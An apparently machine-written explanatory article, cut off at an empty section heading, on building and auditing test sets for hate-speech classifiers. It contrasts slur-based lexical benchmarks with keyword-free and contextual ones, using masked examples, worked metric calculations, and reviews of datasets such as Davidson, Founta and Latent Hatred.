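# Lexical and contextual test sets for LLM hate-speech classifiers

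## Explicit and keyword-free hate speech, and the test sets built from each

A hate-speech classifier is a program that predicts whether a piece of text, usually a social media post, is hate speech. Developers evaluate it on a test set, a collection of posts that people have already labelled as hateful or not, and count how often its output matches the label.

How many hateful posts a classifier catches depends heavily on which posts the test set contains. In a lexical test set, a reader could recognise most of the hateful posts by their words alone, such as slurs, threats or openly hostile terms. In a contextual test set, the reader has to infer the hostility from what a post implies, background knowledge or the surrounding conversation. A classifier can score above 95% on a lexical set and still miss half the hateful posts in a contextual one.

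### What counts as hate speech

At their core, most definitions of hate speech describe abuse aimed at a protected group, or at a person because they belong to one. Protected groups are those that laws or platform rules single out by characteristics such as race, religion, sex or disability. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher, 2025) analyzes 20 definitions from research papers, platform rules, official documents and two chatbots. Almost all contain the same four elements: a form of communication, a target, malevolent content, and a link, absent from ordinary insults, between the attack and a characteristic that the attacker ascribes to the target's group.

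There is little agreement on the definition of hate speech beyond its core. The United Nations' *Understanding hate speech* gives a working definition that covers attacks on people "on the basis of who they are", and adds that international law has no universal definition. *HatePRISM* (2025) compared the laws of 14 countries and found that only 43% of them had specific definitions for online hate speech. Hate-speech datasets also vary in how they define the term. Of the 135 in the survey *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), 71 use an earlier definition, 41 have their own and 23 report none.

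*To Jev or Not?* (Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos, 2026) compares how four datasets define hate speech. Dynamic consists of texts that annotators wrote to fool classifiers, and its definition excludes attacks on people solely for being male, white or heterosexual. Measuring Hate Speech consists of comments from YouTube, Reddit and Twitter, and its definition covers anyone attacked over an innate characteristic. A post that abuses men solely for being men can therefore be labelled hateful in Measuring Hate Speech but not in Dynamic, even when annotators apply both definitions correctly.

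Melis and colleagues found that only some definitions of hate speech mention implicit hostility. This matters for keyword-free hate because an annotator whose definition omits implicit hostility has little reason to mark a politely worded post as hateful.

Giving a classifier the dataset's definition doesn't reliably improve its agreement with the dataset's labels. When Paschalides and colleagues gave models each dataset's definition and label descriptions, up to 28% of a model's answers changed. Agreement with the labels improved significantly in 29% of the comparisons and worsened significantly in another 29%.

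### Slurs and hatefulness are separate properties

*Understanding Abuse* (2017) distinguished explicit from implicit abuse, and researchers still use the distinction. Explicit abuse is language whose potential to be abusive is unambiguous, such as text containing a racial or homophobic slur. Implicit abuse doesn't immediately denote abuse, though its connotations may be extreme. In explicit hate speech, then, the hostility is in the words themselves, while in implicit hate speech the reader has to infer it.

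In practice, researchers often replace this distinction with a cruder one: does the post contain a word from a list? Yin and Zubiaga (2022), in *Hidden behind the obvious*, did this with 1,532 slurs and 298 swear words, and pointed out that the result is not the same as explicitness in the linguistic or social sense. What the crude version does make clear is that the presence of a slur and the hatefulness of a post can vary independently. Invented examples, with slurs and groups masked, fill the four possible cells:

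| | Hateful | Not hateful |
|---|---|---|
| **Slur present** | "Throw every [SLUR] out of this country." | "A man on the bus called me a [SLUR] today." |
| **No slur** | "This was a safe street until [GROUP] moved in." | "The [GROUP] bakery on our street opens at seven." |

In the purest form of lexical test set, almost all hateful posts contain slurs and almost no harmless posts do. Because the presence of a slur nearly always matches the label, a high score can't show whether a classifier has learned anything beyond recognizing slurs.

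The Davidson dataset contains about 25,000 tweets that its builders gathered by searching for listed terms. By Yin and Zubiaga's count, only 22 of its 1,430 hateful posts lack a slur or swear word, as one would expect from that search. But 3,992 of the 4,163 posts that annotators considered neither hateful nor offensive also contain a listed word. Nearly all the hateful and harmless posts therefore fall in the top row, which holds posts with keywords, so a word filter would catch almost all the hate but also flag almost all the harmless posts.

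The proportions differ again in the much larger Founta dataset, where 46% of the hateful posts and 92% of the normal ones contain no listed word. The share of normal posts that contain a listed word matters as much as the share of hateful posts that contain one.

### Degrees of keyword-free

In its weakest sense, "keyword-free" means that a post has no slur. "I despise [GROUP]" fits that definition, but a reader can see the hostility without inference, and a slightly longer word list would catch it. From here on, "keyword-free" has a stricter meaning: a keyword-free item is a hateful post with no slurs, profanity or openly hostile words.

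Whether a post counts as keyword-free depends on who checks and with what list, so finding no match in a lexicon is weak evidence that a post contains no abusive words. In *Implicitly Abusive Language*, Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Eder (2021) used a lexicon of abusive words to pick out apparently implicit posts from five datasets, then read 500 from each. On average, 14.5% of these posts contained an abusive word that the lexicon lacked. In OffensEval, one of the five datasets, the figure was 34.4%.

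Posts that meet the standard still differ in how easily they can be recognized from their vocabulary. Wiegand and colleagues treat statements that cast a group as criminals as a separate subtype because these statements rely on verbs like "steal" that are negative whoever the subject is. They expected software to detect them fairly reliably. By contrast, a stereotype such as a group being "good at making money" contains no negative words.

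In *SoftHateBench*, Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz (2026) studied posts that go further and take the form of reasonable argument. A typical text states a value most people share, such as the safety of the community, and claims that a named group threatens it. It leaves the reader to draw the unstated conclusion that the group should be driven out. Su and colleagues call this "soft hate" and reserve "implicit" for irony, euphemism and code. Both are implicit hate under the broader definition given above.

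A stricter kind of keyword-free post also names no group. One example from Wiegand and colleagues, "Get back in the kitchen", doesn't mention women or anyone else. Work reviewed in *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) has found that hate-speech classifiers associate the names of groups themselves with toxicity. A classifier may therefore flag a keyword-free post about [GROUP] because of the group's name rather than the post's meaning, and it can't use that cue when the post names no group.

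### Two meanings of "contextual"

Researchers use "contextual" for two kinds of hostile post. In the first, the hostility follows from the text plus general knowledge. In the second, it depends on information outside the text, such as earlier posts, the speaker's identity or current events. Only that outside information counts as external context here. Contextual test sets can contain both kinds of post, and a low score means something quite different for each.

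In *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?*, Wang, Tao and colleagues (2026) sort implicit hate by the information a judge would need. One of their examples is a whimsical-sounding sentence about the Atlantic Ocean that alludes to enslaved people thrown overboard during the slave trade. Someone who knows that history can judge the sentence without further context. Another example reads "Look at how 'brave' she is for wearing that." This may be mockery of a woman's body or religious dress, or it may be clumsy praise. General knowledge isn't enough to decide, because a judge would have to know who she is, what she was wearing and what came before.

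Items of this second sort appear in datasets that supply only the text. Wiegand and colleagues could not assign 23.9% of the posts in their samples to any subtype of implicit abuse. Some of these posts were as short as "Why so" or "Ouch!", and many made sense as abuse only with a link or attachment that the dataset didn't include. The text "Ouch!" doesn't contain enough information to identify it as abuse, so a classifier that labels it harmless has not failed at inference.

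External context can also make a hostile-looking post harmless. Members of a group sometimes reclaim a slur and use it among themselves with pride or affection, so the same sentence may be friendly from one speaker and an attack from another. Chance and Chang tested systems on 300 posts containing slurs, labeled by annotators from the communities concerned. The annotators were asked to suppose that the author was in the group, which a classifier given only the text has to guess.

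In *Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events*, Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2025) list five kinds of context (verbal, situational, cognitive, cultural and relational). They argue that toxicity arises when an audience perceives a message as breaking a norm and experiences stress as a result, and so is not a property of the text itself. On this view, an obscene insult in a language its recipient can't read has low toxicity.

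That is hard to reconcile with definitions of hate speech, which mostly depend on whom the abuse targets and why, not on how a given reader takes it. But the practical advice is useful even to someone who doesn't accept the whole theory. Any label on an isolated post assumes some speaker, audience and setting, and the people who build a test set should state those assumptions.

Showing the classifier the context has had mixed results. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) reviews studies from 2017 to 2023 in which adding article titles, usernames or earlier replies raised scores by two to six points, and others in which extra context had no effect or lowered performance. Most systems still classify single comments without access to the thread, according to *Joint Detection of Constructive Speech, Hate Speech and Agreement in Online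 Conversations* (2026).

### The classifiers under test

Four kinds of system come up repeatedly in this field. They differ in where their idea of hate speech comes from.

An encoder classifier is a fairly small language model, such as BERT, that developers fine-tune on labelled posts to classify text. It runs fast and takes little compute, but it learns what counts as hate speech from its training labels, which makes it unreliable on other datasets. Paschalides and colleagues trained DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, and a simpler model based on word and character counts, each on one dataset at a time. Their scores fell by up to 54 points out of 100 on other datasets.

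A prompted LLM classifier is a general-purpose large language model that receives a post, a question and, usually, a written policy. The operator can change the policy by editing the prompt, without retraining the model.

Guard models are language models trained to flag content that breaks a safety policy. Chance and Chang describe three 2024 models that produce different kinds of output. LlamaGuard 3 returns a verdict of safe or unsafe and one of 14 hazard categories. ShieldGemma takes a policy in plain language and returns the probability that a text violates it. WildGuard gives three yes-or-no answers about an exchange between a user and a chatbot.

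Comparing these classifiers on social media posts requires converting their outputs into "hateful" or "not hateful", and the conversion can affect the result. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed slur in Chance and Chang's test, which is a very poor result for moderation, but the researchers used its "harmful request" output to classify posts that weren't requests.

Finally, scoring services are hosted tools that return a number for each category of harm and let the customer choose the cut-off. OpenAI's moderation service is one. The best known has been Google's Perspective API, which publishers and platforms have used to screen comments. *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, from Jigsaw, the Google unit that runs Perspective, gives December 31, 2026 as the last day of service, with no direct help for customers who need to move. Jigsaw attributes the closure to changes in AI capabilities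 and lower demand for a standalone tool. Once Perspective closes, nobody will be able to rerun the many published comparisons that used it as a baseline.

Platforms are turning to large language models for moderation. Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported in March that Meta had started testing moderation tools built on these models and would soon rely less on outside contractors. The Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) says that Meta and other companies are actively moving in this direction. The Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, welcomed the possible benefits but warned that the models struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language. Lexical test sets contain little sarcasm, humour or coded language.

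Older classifiers remain in use because running a large model on every post is often too slow and expensive. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) describes a common compromise in which smaller models handle most posts and the large model handles ambiguous ones. This arrangement can miss keyword-free hate speech, because a post that the small model confidently labels harmless never reaches the large model, even if the large model would have caught it. Testing the large model alone would not reveal this problem.

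### Scoring a word filter on two test sets

The standard measures are easy to understand with a very simple classifier, a hypothetical filter that has a complete list of slurs, flags any post containing one, and lets everything else through.

Set A has 100 hateful posts, 90 of which contain a slur, and 100 harmless posts without slurs. Set B has 100 hateful posts without slurs and 100 harmless posts, 50 of which quote or reclaim a slur. A keyword filter that flags every post containing a slur would flag 90 posts in Set A, all hateful, and 50 in Set B, all harmless.

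| Measure | What it is | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Share of hateful posts that the filter flags | 90% | 0% |
| False-positive rate | Share of non-hateful posts that the filter flags | 0% | 50% |
| Precision | Share of flagged posts that are hateful | 100% | 0% |
| Accuracy | Share of all posts that the filter gets right | 95% | 25% |
| Balanced accuracy | Average of the accuracy on hateful posts and the accuracy on non-hateful posts | 95% | 25% |
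| Macro-F1 | Average of the F1 scores for the two classes | 0.95 | 0.20 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR/(P + R), which is low if either of them is low. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the hateful and non-hateful classes. On Set B, the hateful class has an F1 of 0 because the filter finds none of the hateful posts. The filter leaves 150 posts unflagged, of which 50 are harmless, so precision for the non-hateful class is one third. Those 50 are half of all the harmless posts, so recall is one half. The non-hateful class therefore has an F1 of 0.4, and macro-F1 is 0.2.

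In both sets, the filter flags every post with a slur and no others, so its recall is the share of hateful posts that contain one, which the builder of the test set chose. Pooling the two sets gives an accuracy of 60%, which describes neither. Scoring slices (subsets of the test set, such as all the keyword-free items) is more informative. Across both sets, the filter's recall is 100% on hateful posts with a slur and 0% on the 110 without.

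Sets A and B have equal numbers of hateful and harmless posts, so accuracy and balanced accuracy agree. Real test sets are rarely so even. The portion of Measuring Hate Speech that Paschalides and colleagues used for testing has 782 hateful comments and 2,421 others. A classifier that never flagged anything would get 76% accuracy on it, but a balanced accuracy of 50% and a macro-F1 of about 0.43. One that flagged every comment would get a macro-F1 of 0.196. Paschalides and colleagues report the same score, to three decimals, for BART-large-MNLI on this data. It is an older general-purpose text classifier that they included as a baseline, and it was very probably flagging almost every comment.

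## Checking how far a word list alone can solve an existing benchmark

The word filter is also an easy way to check whether a real benchmark tests more than slur recognition. Many of the best-known English benchmarks contain many slurs because of how their builders found hateful posts.

### Why the older benchmarks contain so many slurs

Hate speech is rare. Founta, Djouvas and colleagues (2018), in *Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior*, estimated that between 0.1% and 3% of tweets are abusive, depending on the type of abuse. If 1% of posts are hateful, finding 1,000 hateful posts by random sampling means labelling about 100,000. HateDay, a later dataset, is a labelled random sample, but most dataset builders have searched for posts that were likely to be hateful.

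Waseem and Hovy published one of the most widely used of these datasets in *Hateful Symbols or Hateful People?* (2016). According to *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019), they collected 130,000 tweets containing any of 17 search terms and labelled about 17,000 of them as racist, sexist or neither. Most of the sexist tweets came from arguments about one Australian television show, and most of the racist ones were anti-Muslim.

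Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues introduced the Davidson dataset in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* (2017). They searched Twitter for terms from Hatebase, a crowdsourced lexicon of hate speech, and found 33,458 users who had used them. From those users' 85.4 million tweets, they drew 25,000 that contained a Hatebase term. Crowdworkers considered only 5% of these hateful, partly because Hatebase includes everyday words such as "bird" and "charlie". Those words also help explain why nearly all the harmless posts in the dataset contain a listed word. They concluded that a small, precise list is better than a long one.

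Founta and colleagues used boosted random sampling instead. They took a random sample of the Twitter stream and added tweets that had strongly negative sentiment and at least one offensive word. The added tweets made up 12.5% of the 80,000 that crowdworkers labelled. This method includes many ordinary posts without listed words, which the Davidson search excluded by design.

Datasets built from searches that rely less on slurs tend to have a larger share of abusive posts with no word from the list. Almost every hateful post in the Davidson dataset contains a listed word, but only about half of those in Founta's do. In AbuseEval, the third dataset that Yin and Zubiaga examined, 74% of the abusive posts contain no listed word. Its tweets came from searches for phrases such as "you are" and "gun control". The comparison is rough because AbuseEval's label covers all intentional abuse, not just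 hate speech.

In *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*, Rahman, Murthy and colleagues (2021) used pooling, a method from search-engine evaluation, instead of keyword searches. They trained five kinds of classifier on each of five older datasets, then ran all the models on a large random sample of tweets. They pooled every tweet that at least one model scored above a threshold, and annotators labelled a random sample of the pool. About 14% of the labelled tweets were hateful, compared with 5% in the Founta dataset. For every 100 hateful tweets with a listed word, the team counted 14.6 without one in the pooled dataset and 10.4 in Founta.

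That is a modest gain. Pooling mostly finds hate that resembles the older datasets, because the models were trained on them. *Overview of the HASOC track at FIRE 2020* (Mandl, Modha and colleagues, 2020) shows how severe this problem can be when a single weak classifier trained on earlier data replaces keywords. Annotators marked 1,856 of the English training tweets as hateful, offensive or profane, but 1,377 of these were merely profane and 158 were hateful.

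### Topic words can give the label away too

A classifier can score well on a benchmark for the wrong reasons even when the benchmark contains few slurs. In *Detection of Abusive Language*, Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019) trained and tested FastText, a simple classifier, on each of six datasets. Its macro-F1 mostly fell as abusive words became less common. It scored 0.882 on Wikipedia comments, where 76.9% of the abusive posts contained an abusive word, and 0.704 on Facebook posts, where 32.7% did.

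The Waseem and Hovy dataset was an exception to the pattern. Only 44.4% of its abusive tweets contained an abusive word, yet the classifier scored 0.805. Wiegand and colleagues found that many of the sexist tweets were about women as football commentators, so words like "football" and "announcer" appeared almost only in abusive tweets. When they gave the trained classifier 500 new tweets that mentioned football or sport, it flagged 70% as abusive, though at most 5% were.

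They then removed 25 of these topic words from the data and retrained the classifier, and its score fell from 0.805 to 0.747. Removing the 17 original search terms instead lowered it to 0.763. A classifier could also succeed by learning three people's writing habits, because two accounts had written more than 70% of the sexist tweets and one had written 99% of the racist ones.

The wider comparison across six datasets is weaker evidence, because the datasets differ in platform as well as in sampling method. Razo and Kübler (2020), in *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, separated these two effects by drawing different kinds of sample from the same collection. On Wikipedia comments, F1 for the abusive class was 0.66 with boosted random sampling and 0.52 with a search for topic words. On another platform, Civil Comments, the figures were 0.34 and 0.29. Platform affected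 F1 more than sampling method did. This doesn't undermine the football result, which comes from a single dataset.

### Count the listed words in both classes

The audit starts by counting how many hateful and how many non-hateful items contain a listed term. A long enough list will match almost anything in either class. Razo and Kübler tried three lists on a sample of Wikipedia comments. The last column below shows the result of using each list as a filter that flags every match.

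| List | Words | Abusive comments matched | Other comments matched | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extended automatically | 2,989 | 91% | 77% | 57% |
| Original | 551 | 80% | 41% | 69% |
| Checked by three native speakers | 151 | 64% | 15% | 75% |

The longest list matches nine in ten abusive comments, but it also matches three quarters of the harmless ones. The shortest list matches the fewest abusive comments but is the best filter. The native speakers rejected words such as "aloof" and "gossip". Wiegand and colleagues used the longest list for their 2019 comparison, so the posts they counted as explicit abuse probably include some with no abusive word.

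Lists built from the same sources can produce very different counts. Yin and Zubiaga found that 46% of Founta's hateful posts contain no listed word, while the figures from Rahman and colleagues imply about 9%. Both teams built their lists from Hatebase and a swear-word site called No Swearing. Rahman and colleagues had removed duplicate tweets, but too few to account for the gap. The likelier causes are different versions of the lists or different matching rules, such as whether a listed word counts when it appears inside a longer one. Anyone who reports such a count should publish the list and the matching rule, and read a sample of the matches and misses.

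The audit also has to use the exact file that people test on. Wiegand and colleagues' version of Founta had 59,357 tweets, 14% of them abusive. Yin and Zubiaga's version had 99,996 tweets, 32% of them hateful or offensive.

Yin and Zubiaga distinguish how often posts contain keywords from how closely keywords follow the labels. They measured the second with a chi-squared test, whose result grows with the size of the dataset. Dividing that result by the number of posts and taking the square root gives Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1. V is 0.16 for Davidson, 0.36 for AbuseEval and 0.76 for Founta. Davidson has the weakest link between keywords and labels, even though its posts contain keywords by far the most often. Yin and Zubiaga partly attribute this to the annotation instructions. Davidson's crowdworkers were told not to judge a tweet by its words alone, whereas Founta's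 worked from brief definitions.

### Score the word list as a classifier

The table below uses Yin and Zubiaga's counts to score the word list as a classifier under the simplest rule, which is to flag any post containing a listed word. The first three columns of figures treat both hateful and offensive posts as the class to catch. The last column covers only the narrower class, which is hate speech in Founta and Davidson and intentional abuse in AbuseEval.

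| Dataset | Recall | False-positive rate | Macro-F1 | Macro-F1, narrower class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founta | 82% | 8% | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| AbuseEval | 32% | 6% | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Davidson | 99.8% | 96% | 0.49 | 0.06 |

On the Founta dataset, a word list with no training scores 0.87. The FastText classifier that Wiegand and colleagues trained scored 0.873 on their smaller version of the dataset. The scores aren't strictly comparable because they come from different versions, but they are so close that the benchmark gives little evidence that the trained model learned more than a list of words.

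When the task is instead to separate hate speech from everything else, the list scores 0.48 on Founta, slightly below the 0.49 for a filter that never flags anything, because most of the posts it flags are offensive but not hateful. An auditor therefore has to score the list on the same task, with the same classes, as the models the benchmark ranks.

A low score for this rule doesn't prove that a benchmark requires inference, because the rule treats all listed words alike, and some slurs are much better signs of hate than others. A stronger baseline is a simple model that learns a weight for each word or short phrase. Davidson and colleagues (2019) trained such models on five Twitter datasets. On Founta, the model detected abusive language much better than hate speech, with an F1 of 0.88 for the abusive class and 0.37 for the hateful class.

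Models that rely on words can also label one dialect as hate speech more often than another. The model trained on the Davidson dataset labelled 4.9% of tweets in African-American English as hate speech, compared with 1.9% of tweets in the English typical of white users. Differences in vocabulary were only part of the cause, since a smaller gap remained in most cases when the researchers compared tweets containing the same keyword.

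A high word-list score shows that a system can pass the test without understanding the posts, but not that any particular model does so, because a model that understood every post would also score well. To check whether a model relies on listed words alone, an auditor can score it only on the posts the list gets wrong. In Founta, these are 5,687 hateful or offensive posts without a listed word and 5,517 normal posts with one. A model that does well on both groups must be using something besides the list.

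Yin and Zubiaga did much the same with BERT, which they fine-tuned separately on each of the three datasets. In all of them, it tended to label abuse without keywords as normal. It also flagged some harmless posts because of their keywords, though less often, and least often on Davidson, which has many harmless posts with keywords to learn from. These results date from 2022 and don't show how current language models perform.

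### Mask the listed words and score the model again

Masking is a more direct test of a given model. The auditor replaces every listed word in the test set with a neutral placeholder, runs the model again and compares the scores. Because masking any words can lower a model's score, the auditor also needs a control run that masks the same number of unlisted words in each post.

Masking the listed words only in the test posts shows how much an existing model depends on them. Removing them from the training posts as well and retraining the model, as Wiegand and colleagues did with their topic words, shows how well a model can do on the dataset without them. For a prompted LLM classifier or a guard model, usually only masking the test posts is practical.

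Masking slurs can lower a model's score even when the model is right. A post that consists of little more than a slur is no longer recognisably hostile once the slur is masked, so a model is right to stop flagging it, whereas "Throw every [SLUR] out of this country" is still recognisably hostile. Annotators should therefore relabel a sample of the masked posts, and the drop should be measured only on those they still consider hateful.

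The placeholder can also reveal the label. If it appears almost only in hateful posts, a retrained classifier will learn to treat it as a slur, and a large language model may infer that something offensive was removed. Masking some ordinary words in the harmless posts reduces the problem.

If the score stays about the same after all these steps, the model didn't need the listed words to achieve it. It may still rely on topic words that no list of slurs contains, as FastText did with "football". Masking a whole test set also gives only an average effect, so finding which word changed a particular decision requires editing individual items.

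### Look for other words tied to one label

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) can find these words without a list. It compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

PMI(word, label) = log₂ [ P(word, label) / (P(word) × P(label)) ]

This is the same as taking the share of posts with the word that carry the label, dividing by the share of all posts that carry it, and taking the logarithm. A PMI of 0 means that the word says nothing about the label, and each additional point doubles the ratio. Suppose a test set has 1,000 posts, of which 300 are hateful:

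| Word | Posts containing it | Hateful posts among them | PMI with "hateful" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 600 | 180 | log₂(0.30 / 0.30) = 0 |
| [SLUR] | 50 | 45 | log₂(0.90 / 0.30) = 1.58 |
| "football" | 40 | 36 | log₂(0.90 / 0.30) = 1.58 |
| "teapot" | 1 | 1 | log₂(1.00 / 0.30) = 1.74 |

"Teapot" ranks highest because of a single post, so the auditor should ignore words that occur in fewer than about ten posts. The slur and "football" get the same score, and only a person can judge that the slur is a reasonable sign of hate and "football" is an accident of how the posts were collected. The auditor should run the same calculation for the non-hateful label, since words can predict that label too. In the Waseem and Hovy data, the search term "gamergate" was linked to tweets that were not abusive.

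When Wiegand and colleagues ranked words this way, the top ten in Founta were all insults or swear words. In the Waseem and Hovy dataset, the top four were "commentator", "comedian", "football" and "announcer". In a third dataset, almost 80% of the 256 mentions of one religious group were in abusive posts. As one remedy, they suggest adding randomly sampled posts that contain the suspicious word, since most of these will be harmless.

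Ramponi and Tonelli (2022), in *Features or Spurious Artifacts?*, studied such words in English data from four platforms. They separated misleading words that name an identity group from those that don't, and found that the two kinds need different treatment. Masking these words worked well for making classifiers fairer, but improving the classifiers' performance on new data was harder. They also proposed that dataset builders publish an "artifacts statement", which lists the words most strongly tied to each label, the definitions of the labels and the method used to find the words. They have released code for the calculation.

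PMI describes the dataset, so a strong link between "football" and hate shows only that a model could use the word as a shortcut. Checking whether a model relies on the word requires a further test, such as running it on the 500 new tweets about football and sport.

### Test on a dataset collected another way

Shortcuts created by one team's search terms should stop working on another team's data. The classifier that Wiegand and colleagues trained on the Waseem and Hovy tweets scored 0.805 on held-out tweets from the same dataset but only 0.53 to 0.62 on the other five datasets. Its original score clearly depended a lot on cues that the other datasets lacked.

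A model can also transfer well between datasets without learning much except insults. FastText scored 0.847 on the Wikipedia comments when trained on Founta, and 0.858 on Founta when trained on the Wikipedia comments. In both datasets, about three quarters of the abusive posts contain an abusive word, so recognizing insults could have been enough to get these scores. A second dataset, even one from a different platform, is a useful check only if it differs from the first in how often its hateful posts contain slurs.

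Yin and Zubiaga's results show that an overall score can hide a model's advantage on posts without keywords. On Founta, BERT trained on Davidson scored 0.633 in macro-F1 across three classes, and BERT trained on AbuseEval scored 0.582. The AbuseEval model did better on keyword-free posts, but Founta has so many explicit posts that they largely determined the overall score. Posts with and without listed words therefore need separate scores on the second dataset as well.

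Differences in what counts as hate can also lower the score. BERT trained on Davidson fell from 0.752 on its own dataset to 0.477 on AbuseEval, but Davidson's narrowest class is hate speech, while AbuseEval's covers abuse of any kind, so some of the errors are disagreements between the two sets of annotators. Before attributing the drop to vocabulary, the auditor should have a sample from both datasets relabelled under one definition and measure how much of the drop remains.

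## Collecting and writing hateful items that contain no slur

If a word list can solve a benchmark, the benchmark needs new hateful items that contain no keywords. Its builder can get them in four ways, each with a different weakness: looking for posts online, having experts write them, having people write texts that fool a model, or generating them with a language model.

| Source | Cost | Realism | Control over content | Typical defect |
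|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posts found online | High, because people must read several posts for each usable one | Highest | Low, so rare kinds of hate stay rare | Topic or style gives away the author |
| Items written by experts | High per item, so sets are small | Moderate | Highest | Few authors and repeated sentence patterns |
| Items written to fool a model | High, because it takes trained writers and a live model | Moderate, and better when writers start from real posts | High | Extra difficulty for the model the writers were trying to fool |
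| Items generated by a language model | Low to generate, but people still have to check the labels | Reads as human, but with less variety | High over the group named, lower over whether the item is hateful | A shared style, and many items that aren't hateful |

### Posts found online: Latent Hatred

Searching for slurs won't find posts without them, so some builders search by author instead. For *Latent Hatred* (2021), ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues started from a list of US hate groups kept by the Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights organisation. They took the three most-followed Twitter accounts in each of eight ideological clusters, such as white nationalist, anti-Muslim and Black separatist groups. These accounts posted 4.7 million tweets, retweets and replies between 2015 and 2017.

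The team first identified the 25 nouns, adjectives and hashtags most typical of each ideology and kept only the tweets in this collection that contained at least one. They then ran HateSonar, a classifier from Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues, and dropped every tweet it labelled offensive. Finally, they dropped tweets with any term from Hatebase or No Swearing.

Three crowdworkers then labelled each of about 19,100 tweets. The majority label was explicit hate for 933 tweets, implicit hate for 4,909 and not hateful for 13,291. The crowdworkers couldn't reliably sort the implicit tweets into finer categories, so three trained research assistants did this. The assistants also rejected about 15% of the implicit tweets as not hateful, which left 4,153. At that rate, people have to read about 4,600 tweets to find 1,000 implicitly hateful ones, whereas with random sampling they might need to read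 roughly 100,000.

Some categories were still very small. To expand them, the team trained BERT on the 4,153 tweets, ran it on 364,300 unlabelled ones and sampled 1,800 of the tweets it assigned to each of the three smallest categories. They also added posts from two other datasets. The research assistants labelled all the additions, which brought the total to 6,346 posts. Two annotators then wrote the target and implied meaning of each post.

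| Category | What it covers, with a masked gloss | Before expansion | After expansion | Missed by the best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White grievance | Casts the majority as the real victims of racism (a complaint that only [GROUP] lives count) | 1,455 | 1,538 | 29.6% |
| Incitement to violence | Celebrates a hate group, its ideology or its power (a prediction that Nazism will return) | 1,176 | 1,269 | 36.3% |
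| Inferiority | Implies that a group is worth less (a remark that the best places to live have few [GROUP] residents) | 241 | 863 | 12.3% |
| Irony | Attacks through sarcasm, humour or satire (mock horror that Disney might have to hire Americans) | 134 | 797 | 9.3% |
| Stereotypes and misinformation | Links a group to crime or terrorism, or spreads falsehoods such as Holocaust denial (a sarcastic question blaming [GROUP] for a city's murders) | 1,032 | 1,133 | 23.3% |
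| Threats and intimidation | Threatens a group's rights or safety indirectly (a demand to end all immigration by [GROUP]) | 57 | 666 | 5.5% |

Another 80 tweets fit none of the six categories.

The last column suggests that the expansion made the test easier. The best model missed the fewest tweets in the three categories that grew most, and among those three, it missed fewer as the share of added posts rose. It missed only 9.3% of ironic tweets, although irony is usually hard to detect. ElSherief and colleagues had warned that posts chosen by a classifier may be easier and that posts from other datasets may contain telltale cues. The pattern isn't proof, because veiled threats may just be easier to recognise than praise for a hate group.

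The original scores for separating implicit hate from harmless tweets date from 2021 and are now history:

| System | F1 for implicit hate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| HateSonar | 0.438 | 54.6% |
| Perspective API | 0.552 | 63.7% |
| Model that weighs words and short phrases | 0.644 | 72.7% |
| BERT | 0.689 | 78.3% |
| BERT with extra training examples made by back-translation | 0.704 | 77.5% |

These figures imply that about 36% of the test tweets were hateful. A classifier that flagged every tweet would therefore have had an F1 of about 0.53, and one that flagged nothing would have had an accuracy of about 64%. Perspective's F1 was barely above the first baseline, and its accuracy only matched the second. HateSonar did worse than both baselines, but the test was unfair to it because the team had already removed every tweet that HateSonar labelled offensive, including any implicit hate among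 them.

The word-based model came within about six points of the best BERT model, even though the team had removed tweets with listed slurs. The remaining words were evidently still good predictors of the label.

As with Founta, different studies use different versions of the dataset. ElSherief and colleagues report 22,584 tweets. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* uses 21,480, of which about 33% are implicit hate and 5% explicit. *Aligning Implied Statements for Implicit Hate Speech Generalizability* (2026) uses 18,666, of which 5,460 are hateful.

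### How topic and style give found posts away

Hate-group accounts post repeatedly about a few subjects, so a tweet's topic can reveal what kind of account posted it. If a dataset's hateful items come from these accounts and its harmless items come from ordinary users, a classifier can separate them by recognising who wrote them. ElSherief and colleagues reduced this problem by drawing both classes from the same accounts and filtering both with the same topic words.

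A tweet's topic still influenced their model. It flagged too many harmless tweets that named a religious or racial group, and it associated any discussion of diversity with white grievance. Ranking words by pointwise mutual information (PMI) can reveal such links. Test set builders who also supply training data should not split an account's posts between the two sets.

Judging a post can also require knowing who wrote it. ElSherief and colleagues read the Disney tweet as an attack on non-white workers because a hate group posted it. From another account, it could be an ordinary complaint about outsourcing.

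Collecting posts from several places creates similar problems with style. SBIC, another standard dataset, combines older datasets with posts from a white-supremacist forum and from Reddit pages for abusive jokes. Wiegand and colleagues sampled its implicitly abusive posts for *Implicitly Abusive Language* and found that 40.8% were jokes. Most of the Reddit jokes consist of a question and a short answer, and more than 80% of the posts in that form are abusive. A classifier can do well on them by recognising the form without understanding the jokes. Each source in a mixed test set should therefore supply both hateful and harmless items, ideally in the same ratio as the other sources.

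*ParsHate* (2026) notes that existing Persian datasets under-represent implicit hate because they rely on keywords or user profiles. Its own dataset instead draws posts from different score bands and from every part of a ten-year period. Spreading the sample over time also makes one news event less likely to dominate the topics.

### Items written by experts

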